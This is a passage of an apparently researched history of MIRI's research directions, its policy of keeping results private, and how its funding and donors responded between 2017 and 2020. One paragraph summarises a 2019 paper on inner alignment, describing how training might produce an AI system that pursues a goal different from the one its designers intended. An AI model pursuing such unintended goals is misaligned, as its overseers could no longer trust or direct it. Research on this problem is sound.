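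The new program was much closer to MIRI's mathematics than to the machine-learning agenda it had just let lapse. That agenda aimed to make systems like those of the time safe, whereas MIRI now wanted different foundations. Soares told readers who were not excited by logical induction that they probably would not like the new work either. While working on the program, he came across a solution to the original version of an agent foundations problem, how a system can trust its successor. Open Philanthropy preferred safety research closely tied to cutting-edge machine learning, so MIRI is unlikely to have designed this program to please it.

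Without technical details, outsiders could criticize only the general idea. In the comments on *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a Less Wrong post in which MIRI's Rob Bensinger linked to the update, a reader named Charlie Steiner doubted that new foundations would make systems much easier to understand. He argued that any program that can recognize a cat has to be very complicated, whatever method produced it, though it might be possible to build it from parts small enough for a person to understand. Another reader, John Maxwell, thought MIRI was confusing two very different activities called "optimization". In machine learning, the word usually means finding the lowest or highest point of a mathematical function, but MIRI also used it for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. Nobody outside MIRI could tell whether it had answers to these objections.

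### Why MIRI kept the work private

Under the nondisclosed-by-default policy, MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares gave several reasons for the policy, but said he was describing his beliefs, not trying to convince every reasonable reader.

MIRI was no longer trying to win over the machine-learning field or draw people into it, so it had less need to publish. Soares thought that most research motivated by concern about general AI was already an attempt to influence or build the field, and that MIRI was better suited to working on the central problem directly. He also expected a small group to make the most progress, because some confusions have to be cleared up before others can be.

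Soares also worried that MIRI's results could help people build more powerful AI, and he used two analogies to explain why this was hard to predict. The first was interval arithmetic. Ordinary computer arithmetic gives the square root of 2 as a single, slightly inaccurate number, while interval arithmetic gives two bounds, such as 1.41 and 1.42, and guarantees that the true value lies between them. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so its inventor could safely tell everyone about it. The second was probability theory, which cannot recognize a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares did not know which of the two MIRI's results would resemble. Finding out where an insight led might take years, so he favored caution and possibly very long delays before publishing.

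This worry matters most if general AI is a long way off, because other researchers would need time to build on MIRI's theory. Soares acknowledged that it would matter less if deep learning was already close to producing general AI. But he also gave the need for speed as a reason for the policy, which matters most if general AI is close. The two reasons are consistent only if the date is uncertain. MIRI's staff disagreed about the date, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if general AI came soon.

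Soares and others had also noticed that the fear of discovering something dangerous made them shy away from ideas whose risks they had not yet considered. MIRI tried holding retreats, and setting aside rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Researchers reported that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there. These reports are weak evidence that the research itself improved, because they came from people who knew the purpose of the retreats. Under the new policy, researchers could tell colleagues about an idea first and consider its dangers only when somebody wanted to release it. David Manheim, commenting on Less Wrong, said the problem was familiar from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing some threats in public in case they give someone ideas.

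Soares thought privacy would also help researchers concentrate, though he did not consider this a major reason on its own. Many startup founders had told him that it helped them to work in secret and to take money from people other than venture capitalists. MIRI was encouraging its researchers to follow whatever they found most compelling and to worry less about persuading a wide audience, even in their public work.

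Soares did not think other people were missing much. He compared MIRI's current results, at best, to the hundreds of pages of notes in which Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in a few equations. He thought most scientists could wait for MIRI's equivalent of Maxwell's equations. He often met people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why it had written them. He concluded that they were getting little from his explanations, though their confusion could equally have meant that MIRI needed to explain itself better.

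Finally, MIRI could release a result later but could not take one back once it was out. Waiting would let it decide which findings to develop and whether to share each one with everyone or only with other careful groups. Soares acknowledged that waiting would give others less time to build on a result and make it more likely that somebody would waste effort rediscovering it.

The policy had other costs, which Soares expected to be substantial:

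- MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers.
- It would do less to speed up other people's work.
- It would get less criticism and advice from outsiders.
- It would find it harder to raise money, because donors could not see what they were paying for.
- It would have to put up with the social and practical inconvenience of keeping secrets.

Readers on Less Wrong raised some of the same problems. Donald Hobson pointed out that many future researchers were still students, who needed MIRI's current work to learn the subject and find out whether they were good at it. Another commenter, TurnTrout, was planning a dissertation on related questions and said it would be frustrating to duplicate what MIRI already knew. Both saw some reason for privacy. Ben Pace, the most enthusiastic of the commenters, thought the policy was sensible for making research progress but very bad for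 building a field.

Soares wrote that because of these drawbacks, MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier for most of its research. He wrote that it now seemed workable because MIRI no longer felt that outreach was where it had the most to offer, and because funding seemed "less of a bottleneck than it used to".

This is the clearest evidence that money made the secrecy possible. The person who ran MIRI said it soon after the decision, and he was not flattering donors by telling them that MIRI needed their money less urgently. But he was explaining why MIRI could keep most of its research private, not why it had chosen that research.

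### Taylor's account of secrecy inside MIRI

Jessica Taylor, who left MIRI in mid-2017, gave a more critical account in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). She wrote mostly about mental health crises, including her own, among people in and around the two organizations. She also described how MIRI changed in early 2017, when more people concerned about AI, including MIRI's leaders, were coming to believe that general AI might be only 5 to 15 years away.

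Taylor recalled that MIRI became very secretive and that she learned almost nothing about many researchers' projects. She and others were not supposed to ask colleagues what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to admit that it existed. Instead, they were to discuss their work with an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor also said that people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when general AI would arrive, arguing that a serious public discussion could bring it sooner.

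In the comments, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disagreed, blaming the mental health crises mainly on a separate social circle. He admitted that he did not have hard evidence for everything he said. Taylor responded at length in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). Their disagreement has little bearing on her description of the research policy.

Soares also replied. He thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but felt that she had misunderstood or misrepresented some of their conversations. His main example was her description of a plan for using advanced AI to protect the world, which he had considered only his best concrete idea so far. Taylor answered that she had not meant to present the plan as fixed. Soares said that such miscommunications had been common before she left. He did not comment on the rule against asking about colleagues' work.

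One reason Soares gave in 2018 for keeping research private from the outside world was that it let researchers share ideas with each other before worrying about the risks. If Taylor remembered correctly, the rule against asking colleagues about their projects would have made that harder. MIRI may have relaxed the rule after Taylor left, or Soares may have been describing how people shared ideas within a project.

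MIRI wrote in its review of 2017 that it had increasingly kept results private "since early 2017", and Taylor's account agrees on the timing. She had no reason to give a date that suited MIRI, and she linked the change to forecasts that general AI would arrive sooner, not to money.

### The gifts of 2017

Most of the new money came later that year. MIRI raised $5,849,500 in 2017, more than two and a half times its total for 2016. Four gifts accounted for nearly all of the cryptocurrency it received:

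| Donor | Currency | Value when MIRI received it |
|---|---|---|
| An anonymous investor | Ether | $1.01 million |
| Vitalik Buterin | Ether | $764,970 |
| Christian Calderon | Bitcoin | $367,575 |
| The poker players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley | Bitcoin | $295,899 |

The poker players' gift was part of a matching challenge. Even without cryptocurrency, MIRI raised about $3.4 million, one and a half times as much as in 2016. This included the first $1.25 million of Open Philanthropy's new grant. The number of donors also rose 38%, to 745, so the growth did not come only from a few rich investors.

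In its December appeal, MIRI (2017) set targets of $625,000, $850,000 and $1.25 million. By the end of the month it had raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice its highest target. Cryptocurrency prices were near a peak at the time. MIRI had left large surprise gifts out of its targets because it thought it unwise to count on them.

The table sets the growth of the new program and its secrecy beside MIRI's finances.

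| Date | Research and secrecy | Money |
|---|---|---|
| About late 2015 | Fallenstein begins the predecessor of the new work | MIRI spends $1.65 million in the year |
| Early 2017 | MIRI starts to keep more of its results private | It has about $3.1 million in net assets |
| April 2017 | MIRI announces new exploratory research and is hiring engineers | It expects to spend about $2.25 million in the year |
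| By July 2017 | | The anonymous investor gives $1.01 million in Ether |
| October 2017 | | Open Philanthropy awards its three-year grant |
| December 2017 | MIRI plans to hire about ten research staff in two years | Buterin gives $764,970, and the fundraiser brings in $2.5 million |
| 2018 | MIRI keeps more of its research private than it had expected | It raises just over $5.1 million |
| November 2018 | Soares explains the new research and the nondisclosure policy | MIRI has about 1.5 years of reserves |

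The date in the first row comes from Soares, who wrote in November 2018 that Fallenstein had begun the predecessor about three years earlier. Nobody at MIRI knew then whether her intuitions would work out, and a single researcher's project cost little. MIRI committed to the broader program by April 2017, only a few months after it had struggled to meet its lowest fundraising target. It did not wait for the $6 million that Soares had linked in 2015 to a second research team.

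MIRI may still have expected its income to grow, since the $3 million goal it had set earlier in the year was well above its 2016 total. By December it had raised about $3.16 million, but most of that came from the Ethereum investor and Open Philanthropy, and there is no sign that MIRI was counting on either gift when it began the new projects.

The timing of the secrecy is less clear. MIRI started keeping more results private before the windfall, but in November 2018 Soares described the decision to keep most of its research private as recent. In its review of 2018, MIRI wrote that more of its work had been private that year than Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, had expected. He had predicted "modest" public progress, a score of 3 out of 5, in both decision theory and the study of how an agent can model a world that contains it. He later scored them 2 and 1, respectively.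 MIRI then stopped making such predictions because it could not tell how much it would disclose. The secrecy therefore grew after the money arrived, which is consistent with secure funding having let MIRI extend a practice it had already begun.

### What the windfall paid for

In December 2017 MIRI published budgets for the next two years, before it knew how much the fundraiser would bring in. Comparing them with later figures gives a rough idea of what the extra money changed.

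| Year | Forecast in December 2017 ($M) | Forecast in November 2018 ($M) | Actual spending ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2018 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| 2019 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 6.05 |

The actual figures for 2017 and 2018 are from MIRI's reviews, and the 2019 figure is from its tax return. The $4.8 million forecast for 2019 was the middle of a range from $4.4 million to $5.5 million. It excluded the cost of moving offices, so it is not quite comparable with the total.

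In 2018 MIRI spent about $950,000 more than it had planned. In its appeal that November, MIRI (2018) listed the decisions that the unexpected support had changed:

- It ran more workshops on AI risk for computer scientists and paid all the participants' expenses. There were eight in 2018, starting in February.
- It was more willing to pay competitive salaries, including for senior people such as Kmett.
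- It gave raises to existing staff, some of whom had asked for fairly low pay to keep MIRI's costs down.
- It ran a larger summer internship program.
- It worried less about price when choosing a new office, and spent more on renovating it.

According to its review of the year, MIRI spent about $170,000 on nine research interns and about $300,000 on securing, renovating and fitting out the office. Few suitable offices were available in Berkeley, and MIRI paid for its preferred one two months before it could move in. It also gave $54,000 in grants to two people retraining for work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy had given $150,000 specifically for such grants, so in this case the funder did decide how MIRI would use the money. Most of the remaining extra spending on MIRI's programs paid for the workshops.

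None of these decisions changed a research question. MIRI listed them to show donors that it could make good use of unexpected money, so it might have been expected to mention any new line of research the money had paid for. But it could not easily publicize projects it was keeping private.

Soares wrote in his update that, after its recent financial success, MIRI could afford to approach its agenda "from new and different directions" as well as the old ones. He more likely meant that MIRI could now expand the new work without cutting back on agent foundations than that the new work depended on the money. The projects had already been under way for well over a year, and their predecessor for about three. Two programs of useful size would have been hard to support on the $2.1 million that MIRI spent in 2017.

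In December 2017, MIRI wrote that with about ten times its funding it would first recruit faster, through better-paid trial periods and wider searches. It would probably start new initiatives that addressed the danger from AI in other ways only when it could no longer use money to hire faster. Its income in 2017 and 2018 was about two and a half times that of 2016, so by its own estimate it was still at the stage where it would use extra money mainly to grow.

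Even with the new money, MIRI hired researchers more slowly than it had hoped. It wanted to add ten research staff by the end of 2019. It had added two by November 2018 and three by the time of its annual review, when it thought it would most likely reach six to eight. One workshop participant had joined full-time by then, and about ten others seemed likely to join within a year. MIRI also said the new research was progressing steadily but significantly more slowly than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software. More money could have done little to speed this up in the short term.

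### How much time the money bought

A research group that does not publish may lose donors before it has results to show, and would then depend on its reserves. In 2016, MIRI's reserves of $2.4 million to $2.6 million would have lasted about 1.2 to 1.3 years without new donations.

In November 2018 MIRI had about 1.5 years of reserves on a budget of $4.8 million for the coming year. This implies that it held about

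1.5 years × $4.8 million a year = $7.2 million.

MIRI's reserves had nearly tripled, but they would last only about three months longer than before. If MIRI had kept its 2016 budget of about $2 million a year, $7.2 million would have lasted 3.6 years.

This was partly a deliberate choice. In December 2017, MIRI raised its runway target from one year to a year and a half because it had grown, and it planned to spend money beyond that on further growth. At the end of that month it had net assets of $7.65 million, enough for 2.7 years at the $2.8 million it then expected to spend in 2018. MIRI was more secure then than it had been before or would be for several years afterward, and within a year it had given up much of that security to expand. It spent $6.05 million in 2019. At that rate, the $7.2 million would have lasted 1.2 years, about the same as in 2016.

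The windfall freed MIRI from its donors only briefly. In 2018 it was trying to raise enough each year to pay for the next. It had raised about $4.3 million by late November, so it needed another $500,000 to cover its forecast spending for 2019, or $1.2 million if it grew quickly. The fundraiser brought in $946,981. Open Philanthropy was due to make one more annual payment, which would cover only about a quarter of the 2019 budget. MIRI could therefore keep its results private only as long as other donors kept giving without seeing them.

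*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) found that longer and more secure funding can change what life scientists work on. It studied 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, appointed between 1993 and 1995. Hughes typically supports a person for five years, is lenient at the first review, and lets the scientist change direction freely. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health usually last three to five years and pay for a defined project. Compared with similar scientists who had won prizes early in their careers but relied on ordinary grants, the Hughes scientists published 39% more papers and nearly twice as many in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, and moved further from their earlier topics, so they were apparently taking more risks. But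 Hughes did not choose people at random, it gave them generous budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar. The study makes it plausible that secure money would encourage MIRI's researchers to try unusual ideas, but MIRI had only a year and a half of reserves, while the Hughes scientists were promised five years of support. They also got detailed criticism from leading experts, much of which MIRI gave up by keeping its work private. Because the study measured success by citations, it cannot show whether MIRI's unpublished research was good.

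### Research that could use more money

MIRI's choice of research also changed how much money it could use. For agent foundations, it needed mathematicians who could work independently and who closely shared its sense of which problems mattered. Such people were rare, and MIRI could not get many more of them by paying more. It had therefore planned to grow slowly to a budget of $3 million to $4 million, with 13 to 17 research staff, and then stop growing.

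The new projects needed good programmers. Soares wanted people as capable as Google's best, but they did not need a doctorate or experience in machine learning or research. MIRI's senior researchers now had a clearer idea of what to try next, so they could give new engineers useful work even if the engineers did not share all of their intuitions. In December 2017 MIRI said that it no longer expected to run out of important work for skilled researchers and engineers, and that the amount of money it could use would grow with the number it hired. It called this an important change from its earlier goals.

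After MIRI began the new research, it found that it could use a much larger budget, so it asked donors for more. If it had stayed with agent foundations alone, it would probably have added much of the 2017 windfall to its reserves, because it could not have hired mathematicians fast enough to spend the money.

MIRI also had little reason to choose research because it expected to have a lot of money to spend, since it was short of money when it made the choice. In November 2016 it had more promising job candidates than it could afford to try out. An organization that expects to be rich may prefer research on which it can spend a lot, and Soares did count it in favor of the new directions that engineers could speed them up. But one reason he gave for wanting fast growth, that general AI might come soon, had nothing to do with income.

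Part of the money that MIRI spent on recruiting in 2018 probably went to offset the effects of its own secrecy. A group that publishes can attract researchers with its papers and judge them by how they respond. MIRI expected to lose much of this advantage, and Soares said it would work hard to make up for the loss in recruiting. The workshops were one way to do so, because they let MIRI meet possible recruits in person without publishing anything. They were open only to people whom Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI computer scientist who helped with recruiting, thought were probably good enough to hire.

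MIRI had also relied on people accepting less pay than they could earn elsewhere. Taylor knew when she joined in 2015 that she was giving up a better-paid job at Google. Engineers with offers from such companies were harder to attract for less pay, especially to projects they could not read about beforehand. As MIRI hired more of them, its budget rose until it had to raise several million dollars every year to maintain its spending. In 2019 it spent about $1.3 million more than it took in.

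## 2018 to 2020: how donors judged research they could not read

From November 2018, MIRI asked donors to pay for research they mostly could not read. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI the first prominent research organization to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios the step was useful "if only so that it generates data" about the consequences.

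Donors therefore lost their usual way of judging MIRI. They could still rely on its earlier results, trust in its staff, private briefings, or the few things it continued to publish.

### Open Philanthropy's committee

Open Philanthropy increased its support within three months of the announcement. In February 2019 it awarded MIRI a two-year grant for general support, on top of the three-year grant of 2017, and in November it raised the total to $2,652,500. In February 2020 it awarded another $7,703,750 over two years, the largest grant MIRI had received up to then.

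Open Philanthropy gave very short reasons for both grants. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its past write-ups, and that a committee had set the amount. It repeated this almost word for word in 2020 and did not discuss the nondisclosure policy either time. The past write-ups predated the policy, so the published case for both grants still rested on logical induction and MIRI's earlier contribution to the field.

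Open Philanthropy set up the committee as an experiment because it had found it hard to decide how much to give its largest grantees in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and includes many of the people who worry about AI. The committee was a small group of Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisers who knew these organizations well. Members read material that the organizations submitted and met to discuss it. Each member then voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several grantees, and could vote to save some of the money for later. Each organization received the average amount that members voted to give it.

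Suppose that four members want to give an organization $1 million and a fifth wants to give it $6 million. It would receive

(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 6) ÷ 5 = $2 million,

which is twice what most of the members wanted. Open Philanthropy chose averaging over majority or consensus decisions so that individual judgment would still count. Nobody can vote for less than nothing, so the method tends to favor an organization that a few people admire and the rest doubt. MIRI had been in that position in 2017, when one reviewer's enthusiasm helped it win a grant despite the advisers' doubts. How the members voted on MIRI is not public, so this may or may not have raised its grants.

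The committee had a different job from the technical review of 2016:

| | Review of 2016 | Committee of 2019 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How good and how relevant is MIRI's research? | How should several organizations share a budget? |
| Evidence | Five papers or results, and long conversations | Material submitted by the organizations, and discussion |
| Judges | Eight academics, four technical advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff | Staff and outside advisers who knew the organizations |
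| Amount | Open Philanthropy chose a figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year | The average of the members' votes |

An organization could do well under the second method without showing anyone a new result. MIRI could also have briefed the members privately, as it had already given a confidential presentation of logical induction in 2016. But Open Philanthropy did not mention a private briefing when it explained the later grants.

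Open Philanthropy said in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, last updated in September 2019, that it was not providing as much oversight and vetting as it would ideally like. It also believed that individual donors sometimes thought it had investigated these organizations more deeply than it had. A donor who could not read MIRI's research might reasonably have taken a $7.7 million grant as a sign that somebody else had read it, which is the kind of reliance Open Philanthropy was warning against.

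Meanwhile, MIRI came to depend on Open Philanthropy for more of its budget. The table compares the funder's general support with MIRI's spending. The 2019 figure is a range because Open Philanthropy added money that November, probably about $0.5 million, but the payment date is unclear.

| Year | Open Philanthropy's support ($M) | MIRI's spending ($M) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.25 | 3.66 | 34% |
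| 2019 | 2.3 to 2.8 | 6.05 | 38% to 47% |
| 2020 and 2021 (yearly average) | 4.38 | 7.27 | 60% |

The last share matches the "roughly 60%" that MIRI (2020) predicted when it announced the grant. Open Philanthropy did not explain why it exceeded its usual limit of half of a grantee's budget. It may have become more confident in MIRI or had more money to give in this area.

Of MIRI's grant, $1.46 million was originally to come from a new funder, Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX who had agreed to support some of Open Philanthropy's grants. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) records the other $6,243,750. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership and other funders covered Delo's part, so MIRI received the same amount.

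MIRI had already adopted its policy of secrecy before these grants, but they made it much easier to maintain. Open Philanthropy had increased its support in 2017 largely because of a new result. This time it increased its support again without citing any new research.

### Smaller funds

Open Philanthropy provided 60% of the money MIRI needed, so MIRI had to raise about $2.9 million a year elsewhere. Some of this came from other grantmakers, most of which had long-standing ties to MIRI.

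The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which the donor Jaan Tallinn funded, gave MIRI $300,000 in early 2020. MIRI had expected $600,000 and had already counted it in its reserves. MIRI did not say why the grant was smaller. BERI may have had less to give, because in 2019 it passed about $2 million to a new grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

That fund combines the opinions of many evaluators to decide who gets its money. It later distributed money from Jed McCaleb as well as Tallinn, and by mid-2022 it had given MIRI nearly $900,000. Both men had been giving to MIRI since at least 2013, so they could draw on years of experience with the organization that a new donor would not have had.

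The Long-Term Future Fund pools money from individuals, and a few managers decide how to spend it. Nick Beckstead ran the fund until its management changed in 2018. He had also led Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, so for a time the two funders' opinions of MIRI were hardly independent. By the end of 2019 the fund had four managers. It gave MIRI $100,000 in 2020, and by mid-2022 MIRI had received over $670,000 in total from it and its sister funds.

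A pooled fund lets small donors support an organization they have not assessed themselves and perhaps could not assess, though some of them might have preferred not to support it.

### A longtime donor who stopped giving

Every December, a donor writing as Larks published a long comparison of AI safety charities on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had a background in finance and compared what each organization had published that year with what it had spent. He had once been a summer fellow at MIRI, had friends there, and had donated to it for many years because he thought its work was groundbreaking and that nobody else would do it. He had also thought MIRI's 2016 move toward machine learning was a mistake, so he did not want more conventional research.

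He was already having trouble judging MIRI's work in 2017. When he asked MIRI for its main achievements that year, it pointed him to posts on a research forum. He preferred to wait for finished papers, and warned that MIRI might produce valuable work that outsiders found increasingly hard to judge. He had understood then that MIRI would do any secret research in addition to its public work. A year later he found that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" in 2018, with a few exceptions.

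Larks thought this gave donors a dilemma. If they fund anyone who claims to be doing important secret work, they will eventually fund a charlatan, but refusing gives researchers a financial reason to reveal ideas that may be dangerous. He accepted that secrecy might be necessary, and that MIRI was the kind of organization that might need it. But a group can also keep its work secret because it has nothing worth publishing, because its members enjoy believing they have exciting secrets, or because it is doing something wrong.

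Larks considered several solutions. Donors could trust researchers whose moral code they understood and knew to be impeccable, but he did not think this described MIRI or many other organizations. Employees could expose wrongdoing without revealing dangerous ideas. Or large donors could read the private work and vouch for it to everyone else. Larks wrote that if MIRI had such an arrangement, he had not been told about it. Open Philanthropy was the obvious candidate, but it had just told other donors not to assume that it had looked that closely.

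He published his decisions in a simple cipher, so that readers could first reach their own:

| Review | MIRI's runway (MIRI's own figure for 2018, his estimates after that) | His decision on MIRI | Where he planned to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.5 years | No, because of the lack of disclosure, and because MIRI already had a large budget and reserves | The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) |
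| 2019 | 1.4 years | No, for lack of disclosure, and because its budget was already quite large | CHAI, GCRI, the research group Ought and the Long-Term Future Fund |
| 2020 | 2.1 years | No, because he could not endorse a large organization after so long without tangible evidence | CHAI, the Long-Term Future Fund and probably BERI |

Secrecy was therefore his main reason for not donating to MIRI, though in the first two years he also cited its recent wealth. He still thought well of the staff and called the small amount of work they released strong. He may also have funded MIRI indirectly without intending to, because the Long-Term Future Fund gave it $100,000 a few months after he planned his first donation to the fund. He had complained that grants to large organizations were a mild "tax" on the fund's donors, who could have judged those organizations for themselves.

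Larks also suspected that secrecy was making MIRI's isolation worse. In 2019 two academic philosophers criticized MIRI's theory of rational choice, functional decision theory. Larks thought that most of their objections were mistaken, but that the philosophers had shown convincingly that MIRI's researchers misunderstood some of the academic work they were arguing against. MIRI replied that a leading philosophy journal had recently accepted one of its papers on the subject.

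Some readers of his reviews thought that donors had lost less than he claimed. One pointed out that few people had checked MIRI's research even when it was public. Most academics had ignored it, and the few outsiders who read it closely, such as Paul Christiano, tended to say they did not see how it would work, which is hard to use as a judgment of the research. Another reader answered that Open Philanthropy had evaluated the public work and given a substantial sum because it liked logical induction. This is a good answer, because a single published result had been worth more to MIRI than years of small donations, and under the new policy a comparable result might never reach a reviewer.

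A MIRI-funded researcher made a better case for giving, arguing that donors should judge an organization by its public output but not disqualify it for also having private output. Spending on private research is like spending on management in that it produces nothing a donor can see, but an organization that does a lot of it may still achieve more per dollar than one that does none. This argument works only if the public output is good enough to justify the whole budget. Larks had compared MIRI's public output with its budget, which was about $6 million by 2019.

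Donors also had MIRI's own reports. At the end of 2019, MIRI told supporters that its research had gone more slowly than expected. Larks gave this little weight because he thought such statements mostly reflect how hard an organization tries to sell itself. Another reader found the admission reassuring and said a cheerful report would have worried him more, but he feared being told years later that the staff had gradually realized the research was doomed. MIRI gave up the program a year after that exchange.

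### Whether secrecy cost MIRI money

Larks was one particularly careful donor. The tax returns give some idea of whether others did the same. MIRI announced its policy in late November 2018, so most of that year's donations came before it, and 2019 was the first full year donors knew about it.

MIRI received $5.5 million in donations and grants in 2018, including $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy, so other donors gave about $4.1 million. In 2019 it received $4.55 million, of which Open Philanthropy probably gave at least $2.3 million. Other donors therefore gave at most about $2.2 million that year, a drop of nearly half.

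Some of the fall was due to cryptocurrency, which made up about 23% of MIRI's contributions in 2018. Even without it, donors other than Open Philanthropy gave about $2.9 million that year, more than they gave in 2019 with cryptocurrency included. These figures are rough because MIRI's accounts may not record a grant in the year the money arrived. But they suggest that MIRI lost a substantial part of its support from these donors just as the secrecy became known.

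Secrecy is only one possible reason. MIRI had told donors in 2018 that money was less of a constraint than before, and some may have believed it. Others may have seen Open Philanthropy's larger grants and concluded that MIRI no longer needed their money. Larks himself gave both secrecy and MIRI's wealth as reasons. The totals also do not separate large donors from small ones, so one or two large donors could account for the whole difference.

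The timing does not point clearly to secrecy either. Just after announcing the policy, MIRI held a fundraiser that brought in nearly twice what it needed to cover its forecast spending for 2019. If the announcement had alarmed many supporters, donations to that fundraiser should have been the first to fall, though some supporters may not have considered the policy until the following year.

Donations from others then recovered somewhat. If Open Philanthropy paid its 2020 grant in two equal parts, other donors gave about $2.7 million that year. This included the $400,000 from BERI and the Long-Term Future Fund, so institutions may have been replacing individuals. MIRI also held no fundraiser in 2020, which would normally have reduced giving by small donors, whatever they thought of its secrecy.

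Any loss of donors like Larks was too small to force MIRI to change its policy as long as Open Philanthropy kept funding it. In 2019 MIRI's donations and grants fell about $1.5 million short of its spending, but Open Philanthropy's next grant alone was about five times that amount. In April 2020 MIRI said the new grants left it in an "unexpectedly good position" to expand its research team.

### Research that stayed public

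MIRI allowed exceptions to its policy. The best known was for Evan Hubinger, who joined after an internship with Christiano at OpenAI. He and MIRI agreed that his research would be public by default. He would check each result for possible harm and try to publish any that did not pose a meaningful risk.

Hubinger worked on inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal it was trained for. Soares had raised the same worry with his comparison to evolution. In a 2019 paper, Hubinger, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described how training might produce a system that searches for ways to reach some goal, and why that goal might differ from the one its designers intended. Larks called the paper excellent. Hubinger wanted to solve inner alignment for amplification, Christiano's proposal to build capable systems step by step from people working with AI assistants.

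He said he needed the exception so that he could work with other researchers, including people at OpenAI and DeepMind. He also said that his views on AI safety had not changed and that he had chosen MIRI as the most convenient place to continue. So the exception probably helped MIRI recruit someone who would not have accepted secrecy. Funding may have mattered indirectly, since general support let MIRI pay a researcher whose agenda was not its own. His work was also closer than most of MIRI's to what Open Philanthropy favored, as Daniel Dewey had preferred Christiano's approach in 2017. But there is no sign that any funder asked for the exception or that MIRI made it to please one.

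The policy seems to have left such choices largely to the researchers. In the discussion of Hubinger's announcement, a commenter who was evidently close to MIRI said that if everyone in a research program thought the work should obviously be public, then it should be, without any bureaucracy. The policy was meant for people who were unsure and might otherwise feel pressed to publish too early. Another commenter, more wary of secrecy in general, had advised a friend not to accept secrets lightly, because people who keep secrets can find it too much effort to talk to outsiders at all. They gave MIRI as an example.

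Some of the agent foundations work also stayed public. Garrabrant and Abram Demski published an illustrated introduction to the subject in 2018. In 2020 Garrabrant proposed a new mathematical description of agents and the choices open to them, and Demski wrote about alternatives to the standard rules for updating probabilities.

Donors could read these exceptions, but they were a poor guide to how MIRI was using most of its new money. Mathematicians and Hubinger produced most of the public work, while MIRI's plans for growth depended heavily on engineers for the 2017 research program. Donors could therefore learn almost nothing from MIRI's publications in these years about whether that program was working.

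## 2020 to 2026: research shrinks while money is plentiful, then a return to fundraising

In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published on 21 December 2020, MIRI told its supporters that its leaders were turning away from the 2017 research program. Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about, a search for practical foundations for safe AI that did not rely on gradient descent, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

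### Why MIRI stopped

Soares did not know why the project had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the subject might be too hard, or the theory behind it might be wrong. He was more confident that it was going too slowly. He thought AI safety researchers faced a deadline, because someone would eventually build general AI whether or not the safety work was ready. He therefore thought it was better to give up on a project that was too slow and look for one that could still affect the first such systems. A year earlier, MIRI had reported "steady progress", though it was already disappointed with the concrete results.

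MIRI had already tried to speed up the research by spending more. Its spending more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, partly to hire engineers for this program, but its leaders still thought the work was too slow.

The pandemic may have hastened MIRI's decision to give up its 2017 research program. In March 2020 MIRI moved most of its operations to more rural areas, where many researchers lived and worked together in small groups. They felt that they were testing ideas faster and changing direction more often, and MIRI called leaving the 2017 program the biggest of these changes. MIRI had expected to spend about $6.8 million that year but spent more than $7.4 million, largely because of relocation and other COVID-19 precautions. Having the money to relocate may therefore have helped MIRI give up the program sooner.

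MIRI did not close the program completely. Some of the program's staff tried to rescue it, some moved to new experiments, and others left because MIRI was moving away from work that particularly suited them. MIRI did not name those who left or say how many there were, but they probably included some of the program's engineers.

Agent foundations work also continued. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. The same problem had limited KWIK learning, one of the methods in the 2016 machine-learning agenda.

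MIRI's leaders had no replacement for the 2017 program. They were just as pessimistic about most other people's safety research, so they did not expect to take up a popular alternative. They were considering whether to house several approaches, explore for a while and then commit to a new one, or reuse parts of the old program in another form.

Years later, a MIRI employee said that, in their personal opinion, an ambitious research push had been the right bet even though it "didn't pan out" and produced essentially nothing. The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so the remark may refer to the last phase of the 2017 program or to an attempt at a successor.

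### MIRI's finances when it stopped

By the time of the announcement, MIRI had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, about $0.9 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. It expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, about as much as in 2020. It told readers of Less Wrong that its "funding situation is good" (MIRI (2020)).

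MIRI ended 2020 with net assets of $9.56 million, its highest total yet. This would have covered only about 1.2 years of spending at the 2020 rate, but Open Philanthropy's two-year grant still had a year to run. A shortage of money therefore does not explain why MIRI gave up the program.

The decision did affect MIRI's fundraising. MIRI ran no fundraiser that winter, partly because it already had strong support and partly because its research was in transition. It told donors it would wait to make its case until its plans were more solid, and it ended up waiting five years.

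### The gifts of 2021

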